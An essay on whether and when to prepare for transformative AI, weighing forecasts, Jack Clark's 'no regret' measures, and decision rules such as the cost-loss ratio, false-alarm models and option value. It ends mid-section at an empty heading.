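# The Costs of Preparing for Transformative AI Too Early

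## What it means to prepare for transformative AI too early

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example by doubling the pace of scientific progress. People who expect it within a few years want governments, companies and researchers to prepare now, by passing laws, paying for safety research, testing models before release or changing careers. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in urging governments to act. They warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. Others expect transformative AI much later. If they are right, some of this effort will be wasted, and those who raised the alarm may find fewer listeners next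 time.

Early preparation means doing something now that a person who knew transformative AI was distant would do later, differently, or not at all. It includes only this extra effort. A company that patches an ordinary security hole is not preparing early in this sense, because it would patch the hole whatever it believed about AI in 2027.

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which transformative AI, or another stated milestone, arrives. A short timeline puts much of that probability within about the next five years. The choice of milestone causes much confusion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things people may be timing, including the first system with a given ability, the first effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These could be years apart. The AI researcher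 Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about extinction expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) very soon, but expect it to change the physical world very slowly. For planning, the right milestone is probably the one the philosopher Toby Ord uses in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the point at which civilisation changes dramatically, because most plans need to produce results before then.

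### Forecasts at the end of 2026

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather have the AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Several of the forecasters wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and their dates have since moved both earlier and later.

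Seventeen days later, Patel (2026) published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose median date for full automation is 2040. Part of the gap between 2027 and 2040 comes from definitions, because automating AI research, automating office work and automating everything are different milestones. The conversation also includes two forecasts of the same event, which are easier to compare. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, gave more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that a sensible plan is needed in either case.

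Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, describes how the meaning of short and long timelines has changed in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought extremely advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years. They argued that work had to start at once because safety research, international consensus and better security at AI companies could themselves take years or decades. People with long timelines saw no evidence that such AI would arrive in the next 30 years and wanted to deal with the problems of existing systems, such as bias and surveillance. Toner thinks this was a sensible debate to have. Now, many people who are considered to have long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 to 20 years, the same range that people with short timelines once gave as a reason to start immediately.

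A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Toner's essay objected that long timelines have shortened only within tech circles. The commenter described a room of computational physicists who laughed when asked whether AI could soon replace them and said it wouldn't happen in their lifetimes. This is weak evidence about when AI will arrive, but it matters for the consequences of a failed warning, because most of the people who will hear the warning are outside tech circles.

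Forecasters can also err by expecting too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found nearly all of them too slow. Leaders of AI companies were the main exception, and they were only a little too optimistic.

### Acting or waiting, soon or late

Suppose a government must decide in 2026 whether to require outside testing of powerful AI models. It doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive, so it faces four possible results.

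| | Transformative AI comes soon | Transformative AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| **Act now** | Trained testers with legal powers find a dangerous flaw and stop the release. | Companies spend years testing for dangers that their models do not pose, and the tests are out of date when the dangers arrive. |
| **Wait** | A dangerous model reaches the public because nobody had the staff or the authority to stop it. | Lawmakers write the rules ten years on, knowing much better what to test. Meanwhile their staff have worked on other problems. |

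The two possible mistakes are acting now when transformative AI comes late and waiting when it comes soon. Most people who favour early action believe that waiting is by far the worse mistake. On this view the losses are asymmetric, meaning that an error in one direction does more harm than an equally large error in the other. Under the cost-loss rule, early action is worthwhile if the probability that transformative AI comes soon is greater than the cost of protection divided by the loss that protection would prevent.

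The table makes early action look better than it is, because testers can miss the flaw, in which case the country pays for protection and still suffers the harm. It also oversimplifies waiting. Waiting has option value, meaning that it keeps a choice open until we know more, but only if we learn more in time. Ord doubts that we will, and expects the uncertainty to last until events are upon us, when only crude responses remain.

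Whether transformative AI arrives soon or late also depends on a preparation's lead time, which is how long it takes to become effective after work on it starts. If training enough testers takes ten years, AI that arrives in nine years is soon, because the training won't be finished. But nine years is a very long time for an emergency order that a minister can sign in a week.

### Four meanings of "too early"

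When the expected year passes quietly, people say that the preparation came too early. They can mean quite different things by this.

The event being prepared for may never happen. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about AI that could sustain itself and multiply if every human died. Cotra thinks it is nearly imminent, while Lee believes it might never happen. If it never does, work aimed only at that danger will produce nothing but side benefits. Nobody in 2035 could tell whether the work had been wasted in this way, because an event that will never happen would look the same as one due in 2045.

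If transformative AI does arrive, but later than expected, early preparation keeps some of its value, depending on how quickly it becomes outdated. Ord notes that there were no large language models nine years before he wrote, and he expects that by 2035 the core technology, the leading companies and the politics may all have changed again. Such changes might make a rule written around the models of 2026 obsolete, while a generation of trained researchers would remain fairly useful.

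Preparing too early is different from preparing for the wrong thing. If a town builds a flood wall and then burns down, it prepared for the wrong disaster. With AI the two problems tend to overlap, because the right preparation can depend on when the technology arrives. Ord gives the example of American export controls on advanced chips, which might help if transformative AI arrives in 2028. By 2035 they could have backfired by pushing China to build its own chip industry and giving it 13 years to become good at it.

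Finally, the preparation may have worked, which to an outsider looks the same as the threat never having existed. In *Import AI 410*, Jack Clark (2025) imagines a policymaker who does what worried AI experts ask and so averts or delays a catastrophe. Most people had never heard of the danger, and most of those who had did not believe in it. The policymaker becomes known for having done something, but nobody can easily say whether it was any good.

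Current forecasts can appear wrong because people acted on them. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows development, and in the same post they call for a slowdown. If companies took the advice, 2027 would pass without such a system, and many people would conclude that the forecast had failed. But "we prevented it" is also a convenient excuse for anyone whose warning was wrong. The claim is credible only when someone can point to what would have happened and which action stopped it.

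### Wrong forecasts and sound decisions

Ord describes a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. Ord thinks this is irresponsible. Suppose the mayor moves the nearest families out instead. Four times out of five, the volcano stays quiet and the town has had a false alarm, which is a warning followed by no event in the stated period. A mayor who ignored the warning would have avoided disaster only by luck, and moving the families was still right if a one-in-five chance of losing them outweighed the cost of moving them.

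So a quiet year does not by itself show that preparing for a bad one was foolish. Whether the decision was sound depends on what the mayor knew at the time about how likely a bad year was, how much preparing would cost, and how large the loss would be.

This defence weakens each time it is used, though. If the experts announce a 20% chance every year for ten years, and the years are independent, the probability of ten quiet years is 0.8^10, or about 11%, which is unlikely but believable. If they had announced 50% each year, the probability would be about one in a thousand, and the town should stop relying on them. AI forecasts are harder to score because each one usually covers many years and overlaps with the last.

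### What early preparation can cost

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative someone gives up when they spend money, time or attention on something else. Clark describes a government office whose overloaded staff could take up AI properly only by dropping other work, such as their constituents' medical problems. Premature regulation is law that legislators write before they understand the technology well enough, so that it burdens the wrong people or misses the danger, and is then hard to change.

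Burnout is the exhaustion of people who work for years as though the emergency were next month. In a LessWrong post, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed that if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically as it did in 2025, people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Credibility cost is people's reduced willingness to heed warnings after an earlier one appears to have failed. Ord fears that by 2035 people may regard ideas about AI risk as discredited simply because so many years have passed.

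### Jack Clark's list

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who has led its policy work, tried in March 2025 to sort preparations by whether he would regret them. In issue 405 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, he wrote that he expected powerful AI soon, likely within the current US presidential term, but was uneasy about betting policy on it.

Until then he had pushed for what he called "no regret" actions: independent organisations that measure and evaluate AI, government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chip factories and power generation, and better security at the leading developers. He thought all of these would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. But someone who fears that AI is moving too fast might regret the investment in chip factories and power generation a great deal.

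Then he named three things that one might do on a very short timeline and regret on a long one.

Extreme security at the leading labs would make hacking and insider theft less likely, but it would also make the people working there miserable. If transformative AI took longer to arrive than expected, these security measures would slow technological progress, and labs that had found them onerous might later abandon strong security altogether.

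Mandatory third-party testing before release would replace a voluntary practice. Clark called it extremely costly because it adds friction to development and invites a backlash. He saw an early sign of that backlash in the fight over SB 1047, a California safety bill for large AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024.

Loud warnings about specific misuses, perhaps with demonstrations, might persuade policymakers. If the misuses then didn't happen, the person who gave the warning would look alarmist, and policymakers would be less responsive to later risks. Clark added that publicizing misuses may give someone the idea of trying them, but he considered that a danger on any timeline, so it isn't really a cost of being early.

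Security appears on both of his lists, which suggests that the amount of preparation matters more than the type. Much of the regret he describes comes from the reaction to doing too much. A lab that overdoes security and then abandons it could end up less secure than one that improved slowly.

Critics of the essay objected that Clark gave too much weight to annoyance and slower progress, given that his own company takes the danger to include the death of everyone. They added that Anthropic's founders had presented it as a company that would not fuel the AI race. Others replied that the critics had misread where his argument was heading. Clark asked whether his "no regret" actions would be enough if powerful AI came in late 2026 or 2027, and answered "almost certainly not!" They took him to be persuading himself that more burdensome measures were needed.

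The second reading fits the text better, but the objection still has force against two of his three examples. For lab security and compulsory testing, the harms he names are mostly friction and delay, much of which would fall on companies like his, and he doesn't estimate their size. Friction and delay would outweigh the reduction in risk only if catastrophe were very unlikely or the measures were very ineffective. The objection is weaker against dramatic warnings, because they put at risk the ability to warn again, which someone who takes the catastrophe seriously should want to keep.

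Others have looked for measures that avoid the choice. The policy analyst Dean Ball, lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that many steps against catastrophic risk also make products more reliable and reduce present harms. He preferred such "robust" steps to betting on one vision of the future. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Tawil takes a similar approach to jobs, recommending better data collection and pilot schemes for wage insurance and training. These are cheap, and a government could expand them quickly if the worst forecasts came true.

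Clark's "no regret" measures may not be enough. Mowshowitz applies a stricter standard, under which a plan is bad if it assumes there is time beyond 2027, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. By Clark's own account, his list fails the first test. Compulsory testing could pass the second if the law expired after, say, five years unless the legislature renewed it.

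## When a small probability justifies acting: decision rules for unequal losses

Clark asked whether he would regret each measure. The answer depends on how likely the danger is, how much the measure costs and how much harm it would prevent. Weather forecasters have had a rule for combining these three factors since the early twentieth century. Most arguments for preparing early for transformative AI are versions of that rule, though some leave out a factor.

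### The cost-loss rule

The meteorologist David Richardson sets out the standard case in *Predictability and economic value*. Someone can pay a cost C to protect against bad weather, or risk a loss L. Suppose a council is deciding whether to grit its roads on a night when ice has probability p. Gritting costs C whether or not ice forms. Not gritting costs L if ice forms and nothing if it doesn't, an average of p × L. So the council should grit when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

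It is ordinary to pay for protection against something that probably won't happen. The estimates of C/L that Richardson gathered from earlier studies are low: 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, 0.03 for drying raisins, and 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards. An orchard owner who acts only when bad weather is more likely than not will lose a lot of fruit.

The ratio of the cost of acting (C) to the loss that acting would prevent (L) depends on who is deciding, so two people who believe the same forecast can rightly make different choices. With compulsory testing of AI models, companies would pay much of C, while the public would bear most of L.

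In Richardson's version protection works completely. Preparations for AI won't, so let e be the share of the loss that protection prevents. Someone who protects pays C and still expects to lose p × (1 − e) × L. Someone who doesn't protect expects to lose p × L. Protection is worthwhile when

p × e × L > C

Suppose a testing programme costs 2 units, a catastrophe would cost 100, and testing would prevent half of that loss. The expected savings exceed the cost of testing when the probability of catastrophe is above 2 / (0.5 × 100), or 4%. A government that puts the probability at 10% would expect to save 5 units by spending 2. At 1%, it would expect to save only half a unit for the same spending.

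The p in this formula is the probability of the loss, which people easily confuse with the probability that transformative AI arrives. Erdil puts the chance of an early intelligence explosion at 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at 50% or more. Whether this difference matters depends on the measure. Suppose, for illustration, that an explosion has a one-in-ten chance of causing the catastrophe. Then the probability of the loss is 2% on Erdil's figure and at least 5% on Kokotajlo's. With a threshold of 4%, Erdil should reject the testing programme and Kokotajlo should support it. Both should support a cheaper measure with a threshold of 1%.

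Richardson notes that the rule suits someone who cares only about average expense in the long run. That average is useful to a council, which faces many icy nights, but transformative AI arrives only once. The rule is probably still a fair guide for governments, because they face many one-off dangers, and a government that ignored every 5% risk would eventually suffer for it. It is a worse guide when a loss would be so large that there would be no later decisions to average it against.

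### Ninety-nine false alarms

The AI researcher Katja Grace applies this arithmetic to people who are afraid of crying wolf about AI. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as turning out for nothing, the village should accept as many as 99 false alarms for each real wolf, because a hundred turnouts are no worse than losing one flock. Grace complains that people treat a single unfulfilled warning as shameful. Those who see a real but modest risk then keep quiet until the danger is undeniable.

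This seems right as an answer to anyone who thinks one false alarm refutes the person who raised it. But in Grace's example, the villagers save the whole flock whenever they come, and they come as readily to the hundredth alarm as to the first. If they saved only half the flock, the acceptable number of false alarms would fall from 99 to 49, and it would fall further if they grew tired of coming.

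Lost credibility lowers e, the share of the loss that acting prevents. Suppose one false alarm makes companies and officials slower to respond, so that the next testing programme prevents 40% of the loss instead of 50%. The threshold for acting then rises from 4% to 5%. If the programme prevents only 30%, the threshold rises to about 6.7%. These increases are modest, and a danger with a 10% probability would still justify acting in either case.

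Before a government raises the first alarm, it should also count the credibility it would lose if the alarm proved false. In this example, a second danger, with a probability of 10%, will follow whatever happens with the first. A programme against the second danger is worth 3 units if people still trust warnings, and 2 units if e has fallen to 0.4. A false alarm today therefore loses an extra unit later, which raises the threshold for today's alarm from 4% to about 5.9%. If the second danger had a probability of 50%, today's threshold would be almost 13%. The best reason to hold back a warning is that a better-founded one is likely to follow. A government that expects no further dangers has no reason to save its credibility for later.

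### When the villagers stop coming

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) adds the villagers' impatience with false alarms to the cost-loss rule. In its example, six villagers run about the hills for an hour at $10 each, so responding to an alarm costs the village $60. A wolf takes three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is therefore 0.1, and the boy should shout when there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf. Up to nine in ten of his alarms would then be false, whereas Aesop's villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

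In the model, only a fraction of people act on a warning, and that fraction shrinks as false alarms become more common. A forecaster who warns at lower probabilities raises more false alarms. Roulston and Smith use the simplest relation that fits, in which the share of people who respond equals the probability at which the forecaster starts to warn. They also assume that forecasts are reliable and every probability from 0 to 1 comes up equally often. Under these assumptions, the best warning threshold when protection is very cheap is 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas the ordinary cost-loss rule would have the forecaster warn at almost any probability.

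Applying their formula to protection that costs next to nothing shows where the 58% comes from.

| Forecaster warns above | Share of losses on days with a warning | Share of people who respond | Share of losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 91% | 30% | 27% |
| 58% | 66% | 58% | 38% |
| 90% | 19% | 90% | 17% |

If a forecaster warns whenever the probability of disaster reaches 10%, the warnings cover nearly every disaster, but hardly anyone heeds them. People do heed a forecaster who waits for 90%, but most disasters then arrive without a warning. Roulston and Smith point out that the UK Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high under the ordinary rule and about right under theirs.

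The 58% figure depends on how quickly the public loses patience, a relation that Roulston and Smith say is poorly understood, so it should not be read as how sure people must be before they warn about AI. With a more tolerant public and a C/L of 0.01, the best threshold drops to about 30%. Warning at 30% instead of 1% can then cut average costs by more than half. But if the public is intolerant and confident forecasts are rare, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because people respond only to forecasts that are nearly certain.

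AI looks more like the second case, since experts are unlikely to agree on a 90% chance of catastrophe in time for anyone to act on it. People also hear weather warnings often enough to learn how many are false, but few have heard enough distinct AI warnings to have a sense of this.

Roulston and Smith advise forecasters to publish probabilities and leave the decision to the people who bear the costs. A forecaster who only issues a warning has already decided for everyone what protection costs them and how many false alarms they will tolerate. Keeping the forecast separate from the decision is harder with AI, because many of the forecasters are also campaigners. A reader who dislikes Lifland and colleagues' call for a slowdown may well discount their forecast too.

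### Preparing for an early date without predicting it

Many preparations have to be ready by some date, and a planner can finish them too early or too late. The economist Clive Granger studied this problem in a 1969 paper, reprinted as *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (Granger, 2001). He recommended deliberately biasing the prediction one acts on when errors in one direction cause larger losses.

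*Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) gives the result in a form that fits AI timelines well. If each year of being ready too early causes a loss of a, and each year of being ready too late causes a loss of b, the planner should choose the date by which the probability of arrival is a/(a + b). Moving the planned date slightly earlier adds to the loss at rate a if AI has not arrived by then, and reduces it at rate b if it has. At the chosen date, these two effects balance once weighted by their probabilities. With equal losses, this date is the median. If a year late is nine times as bad as a year early, it is the date by which AI has a 10% chance of having arrived.

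Ord's distribution for the arrival of transformative AI, in his March 2026 Forethought essay, has a median of 2038 and puts a one-in-ten chance on the first three years. A planner who accepts those figures and the nine-to-one loss ratio should aim to be ready by about 2029. The planner's forecast should still be 2038 or, better, the whole range. Ord recommends that governments hedge by giving early dates somewhat more weight than their raw probability, though he suspects that some people already working on AI risk have gone past hedging and are betting on an early date.

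The gap between the two dates grows with uncertainty. *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Cain and Janssen, 1995) tabulates this gap for bell-shaped distributions. The planner should shift the date by 0.67 standard deviations if one error causes three times as much loss as the other, and by 1.34 if it causes ten times as much. Cain and Janssen worked with an estate agent for whom overvaluing a house was about one and a half times as costly as undervaluing it, so the agent had good reason to lower valuations. Those valuations would therefore be too low as estimates of what the houses were worth.

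When cautious people give the date they are preparing for as the date they expect, they look like bad forecasters if that year passes without transformative AI, even though they were only planning carefully. Even an honest single date can mislead. Kokotajlo's distribution, as Ord reproduces it, peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance that AI matching top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would exist by then.

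The a/(a + b) rule works for a distribution of any shape, including the long-tailed distributions of AI timelines, and *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) extends it to a wider class of unequal losses. The assumption that each further year of lateness adds the same loss is more doubtful. If the catastrophe comes before the defences are ready, being one day late is as bad as being ten years late. The planner then has to apply the cost-loss rule to each year, asking whether the chance of catastrophe in that year is large enough to justify the expense of being ready.

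When the cost of protection recurs, the probability of catastrophe should cover the same period as the cost. Suppose a testing programme costs 2 units a year and would prevent a catastrophe that causes a loss of 50. Testing is then worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe that year exceeds 4%. If a 20% chance of catastrophe is spread evenly over the next ten years, the yearly probability is only about 2%, and ten years of testing cost up to 20 units to prevent an expected loss of 10. A government that compared the 20% with the 4% threshold would approve a programme that does more harm than good. Supporters of early action often quote the probability for a decade beside the cost for a year. They have a better case for preparations that are mostly a single expense, such as drafting an emergency law. A government can also stop an annual programme when it learns more.

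### How far trust should fall after a quiet year

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander works out how much credibility someone should lose for warning of a small risk that comes to nothing. His example is the war in Ukraine. One theory gives a 2% chance that Russia will use a nuclear weapon each time America sends a new type of weapon, and the other gives no chance. If the two theories start out equally likely, each delivery that passes without a nuclear strike multiplies the weight of the first by 0.98 and leaves the second unchanged. The probability of the first theory falls from 50% to 49.5% after one delivery, and to 0.98³ / (0.98³ + 1), or 48.5%, after three.

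If the first theory had put the chance at 90% each time, three deliveries without the event would have cut its probability from 50% to about 0.1%. The same run of non-events therefore counts heavily against a forecaster who gave the event a high chance each time, but barely at all against one who gave it a low chance.

Alexander thinks critics of AI safety ignore this difference. He compares them to a patient taking an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may be unsafe, then 250 mg, then 500 mg. The patient survives each dose, decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. In the same way, each larger AI model that does no great harm seems to discredit the people who wanted to check it first.

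The comparison is good, but it assumes that powerful AI would be catastrophic, which need not be true. Every drug is toxic at some dose. Alexander says AI must likewise become powerful at some level of technology, and few people would now deny it, but someone who expects powerful AI to stay manageable isn't making the patient's mistake. Small losses of trust also add up. After fifty quiet deliveries, the probability of the 2% theory would be down to about 27%. Alexander accepts that people should eventually stop listening to some repeated warnings, such as those of a pundit who announces before every election that the winners will abolish elections.

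A decision rule for small probabilities doesn't help if the audience ignores the probability. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf, decide that the boy's probabilities were wrong and call him an alarmist. Nobody can score a warning that something "could be dangerous", and Grace admits that this lets an alarmist raise any number of alarms without ever being wrong. Grace's remedy is to keep long records of people's forecasts and score them properly. This would be slow, because even if twenty independent warnings each correctly gave a 5% chance, there would be about a 36% chance that none of the events happened.

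### The loss that preparation prevents

Arguments for early action often rely on the size of L. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) includes the calculation that a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to roughly 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. That is a strong reason to look for ways to reduce the risk, but not yet a reason to adopt any particular one. If testing cost 2 units and prevented only 1% of the 100-unit loss, it would save at most 1 unit, so it wouldn't be worth doing even if the catastrophe were certain.

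There is probably less evidence for e than for any other number in the rule. A government can instead work out how large e would have to be to justify testing. With a 10% probability of catastrophe, testing is worthwhile if it prevents more than a fifth of the loss, and people who know something about testing can at least argue about whether it would. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) recommends a similar breakeven analysis to regulators who can't assign probabilities. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should go ahead without knowing where in that range the benefits fall. The method fails when the range runs from well below the cost to far above it, as it usually does with AI.

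L also depends on when AI arrives. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* estimates that the future would be worth 30 to 50% more if AI came at a medium date than if it came soon, chiefly because a very early arrival makes extreme concentration of power more likely. On that view, preventing an AI takeover saves less if AI comes soon, so early action would have to reduce takeover risk by more to make up the difference.

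### Very large losses and very small probabilities

As L grows, the threshold C/(e × L) shrinks towards zero. If the loss in the testing example rises from 100 units to a million, a probability of one in 250,000 is enough to justify the programme. Anyone with a sufficiently terrible story, however far-fetched, could demand money on this basis. Philosophers call it fanaticism to follow the arithmetic this far, and many take the result as evidence against relying on expected value alone.

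People who worry about AI usually reply that their probabilities aren't tiny, and even Erdil's figure for an intelligence explosion isn't. This fairly answers the charge that the whole subject rests on a fantasy, but it doesn't justify every action meant to reduce the risk. One more report or regulation may have only a minute chance of preventing a catastrophe, even if the catastrophe is fairly likely.

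The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose view Sunstein discusses, would have decision-makers consider only credible threats. That is sensible, but people will then argue about what counts as credible, much as they argued about p.

A better reply starts from the fact that preparation can itself do harm. Sunstein warns that an attempt to remove the worst case may create other risks or give up very large benefits. Ord, who favours a moratorium on superintelligence, accepts that it could backfire: computing power might pile up while many developers sat just below the limit, ready to race when the ban ended. Let h be the probability that a measure causes a loss as large as the one it is meant to prevent. The measure is worthwhile when

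p × e × L > C + h × L

In the testing example, a one-percentage-point chance of making things that much worse raises the threshold from 4% to 6%. When L is enormous, C hardly matters, and the condition is that p × e is greater than h, meaning the measure lowers the chance of disaster by more than it raises it. If p is 10% and e is 0.5, the measure removes five percentage points of risk, and a critic has to argue that it adds more than five. If p is one in a million, nobody can tell whether p × e or h is larger, and an enormous L doesn't help because it multiplies both. For the probabilities people actually dispute about AI, they can at least look for evidence about which is larger.

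### When the probability is disputed

Misjudging p can also lead to unequal losses. *When should the fire alarm go off* models a building whose sprinklers come on when smoke passes a threshold, and calculates what happens if the owner misjudges the odds of a fire by a factor of 20. Underestimating the odds could lead to much larger losses than overestimating them, especially for fires that were very unlikely and very destructive. The same is true in the cost-loss example, where mistaken action wastes at most 2 units, while mistaken inaction can lose 48 (the 50 units that testing would have saved, minus its price of 2). But this holds only if the sprinklers do no damage beyond their price. With a large enough h, overestimating the danger could be the worse mistake.

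Some people think it pointless to put a number on p. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Farber (2022) gives runaway AI as an example of a danger whose likelihood is hard or impossible to quantify, and warns that analysts who leave such dangers out could seriously skew their results. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes two decision rules that need less information. Maximin means choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret means comparing each action with the best one available in each possible state of the world, then choosing the action whose largest shortfall is smallest.

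If the catastrophe comes, the country loses 52 units if it tests and 100 if it waits. If it doesn't come, the losses are 2 and 0. Maximin favours testing because the worst loss from testing is 52, compared with 100 from waiting. Minimax regret also favours testing, because the largest regret from testing is 2, compared with 48 from waiting. The two rules can disagree when protection is expensive. If testing cost 30 units instead of 2, its worst loss would be 80, so maximin would still favour it. But its largest regret would be 30, compared with 20 for waiting, so minimax regret would favour waiting. Maximin seems to justify spending too much on protection. Sunstein, following the philosopher John Rawls, finds it most plausible when people care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, but many people care a great deal about what they might gain from AI.

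Minimax regret can also use a range of probabilities if experts offer one. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) shows that, for a choice between a familiar policy and an uncertain one, the rule gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range. The same is true of the testing example. If estimates of p run from 1% to 10%, the midpoint is 5.5%, which is above the 4% threshold, so the government should test. If they run from 0 to 6%, the midpoint is 3%, so it should wait. The dispute about probability therefore becomes a dispute about whose estimates to include, since one expert's extreme estimate can change the decision.

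*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) identifies an odder defect, which is that the choice can depend on options that nobody takes. Suppose preparing costs 7 if AI comes late and nothing if it comes soon, while waiting costs 10 if AI comes soon and nothing if it comes late. The largest regrets are 7 for preparing and 10 for waiting, so a minister who minimizes the largest regret prepares. An official then proposes a subsidy for AI companies that would gain 5 if AI came late and lose 20 if it came soon. Preparing would now mean missing that gain of 5 as well as losing 7 if AI came late, so its largest regret rises to 12, while the largest from waiting is still 10. The subsidy's largest regret is 20, so the minister rejects it, but now prefers waiting to preparing.

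Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough*, examine another alternative, robust satisficing, which means looking for a plan that does well enough across many possible futures instead of the best plan for one. Ball's preference for steps that help whatever happens is close to this. Robust satisficing suits cheap measures better than expensive ones, since an expensive measure will look bad in every future where the danger doesn't appear.

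Regret in the everyday sense is a poorer guide. Ord lists choosing a plan to minimise regret, instead of to maximise impact, among the common mistakes about timelines. He means people who avoid a five-year project because they would feel foolish if AI arrived first and made it useless. That risk might reduce the project's expected value by 20% or even 50%, and the project could still be by far the best thing they could do. Formal minimax regret counts only the value lost, and someone who followed it would go beyond Clark's "no regret" list. In the testing example, they would accept a probable regret of 2 units to avoid a possible regret of 48.

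## Models of what to do now and what to leave for later

The cost-loss rule treats protection as a one-time choice, but a government that rejects compulsory testing this year can reconsider next year. By then it will know more about AI but have less time to prepare, so waiting makes sense only if the added knowledge is worth more than the lost time.

### Two kinds of irreversible mistake

Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish the weights of a powerful AI model, which are the numbers anyone would need to run it. Once copies have spread, the company can't take them back. The model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Publishing it brings a benefit of 30 units if it is safe and causes a loss of 20 if it is dangerous. Publishing today therefore has an expected value of 5, so a company that didn't consider waiting would publish. But suppose a year of tests would reveal which kind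 of model it is, and the delay would reduce the benefit by 3 units. The company could then publish the model only if it was safe, for an expected value of half of 27, or 13.5. The difference of 8.5 units is the option value of waiting.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, made this kind of argument about environmental damage in 1974. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) summarises their conclusion that someone who expects to learn more should take stronger measures against irreversible damage.

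Precaution can be irreversible too. Gollier and colleagues, following the economist Charles Kolstad, point out that a country that invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is low can't instantly get rid of the equipment. Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, argues that climate policy has to balance the risk that too little caution now will force a rush later against the risk that too much will leave society stuck with its investments.

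In AI policy, it is hard to undo an agency staffed with specialists in the wrong danger, or a law that some companies have learned to profit from. Option value, the benefit of keeping choices open, is therefore a reason for a legislature to hesitate before founding an agency, just as it is a reason for a company to hesitate before publishing a model's weights. A temporary law keeps more options open than a permanent one, though companies can't recover what they spent complying with it.

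### What expecting to learn does to caution

Some people in the AI debate say we should delay precautions because we will soon understand the danger better, and others say we should be careful until we do. Gollier and colleagues worked out when each side is right, at least for one kind of danger.

In one model, two economies consume the same product over two periods, and the product may turn out to be toxic. The risk is the same in both, except that scientists in only one of them will learn more about the toxicity before the second period. The harm is proportional to how much of the product has built up over both periods. The model is used to work out which economy should consume less in the first period.

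In the economy where people expect news, they can carry on and cut back only if the news is bad, a strategy the paper calls "learn then act". But they will also consume freely if the news is good, so from today's point of view they face a larger risk later. This is a reason to "act then learn", because prudent people make sacrifices now when they face more risk later, much as they save more when their future income becomes uncertain.

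The balance depends on v, the function that relates people's wellbeing to what they consume. Risk aversion, −v″/v′, measures how much they dislike a gamble. Prudence, −v‴/v″, measures how strongly a riskier future motivates them to save. The paper shows that better information justifies more prevention now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

This condition is easier to interpret for a standard family of utility functions in which one number, γ, describes people's attitude to risk. At consumption x, risk aversion is γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x, so the condition becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. The prospect of learning therefore makes early prevention more attractive to people who dislike risk only mildly, and less attractive to people who dislike it strongly. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions "quite restrictive but plausible", and find that basically the same conditions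 apply whether or not the damage is irreversible.

The result depends on the assumption that harm grows in proportion to accumulated exposure, which may fit the gradual spread of copied models better than a single disastrous launch. Even so, the paper is a reason not to treat either slogan as decisive. Gollier and Treich (2012) conclude in *Option Value and Precaution* that the advice to preserve more flexibility when the future is more uncertain has a weak economic basis, because other effects can outweigh the one that Arrow, Fisher and Henry found.

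### A two-period example

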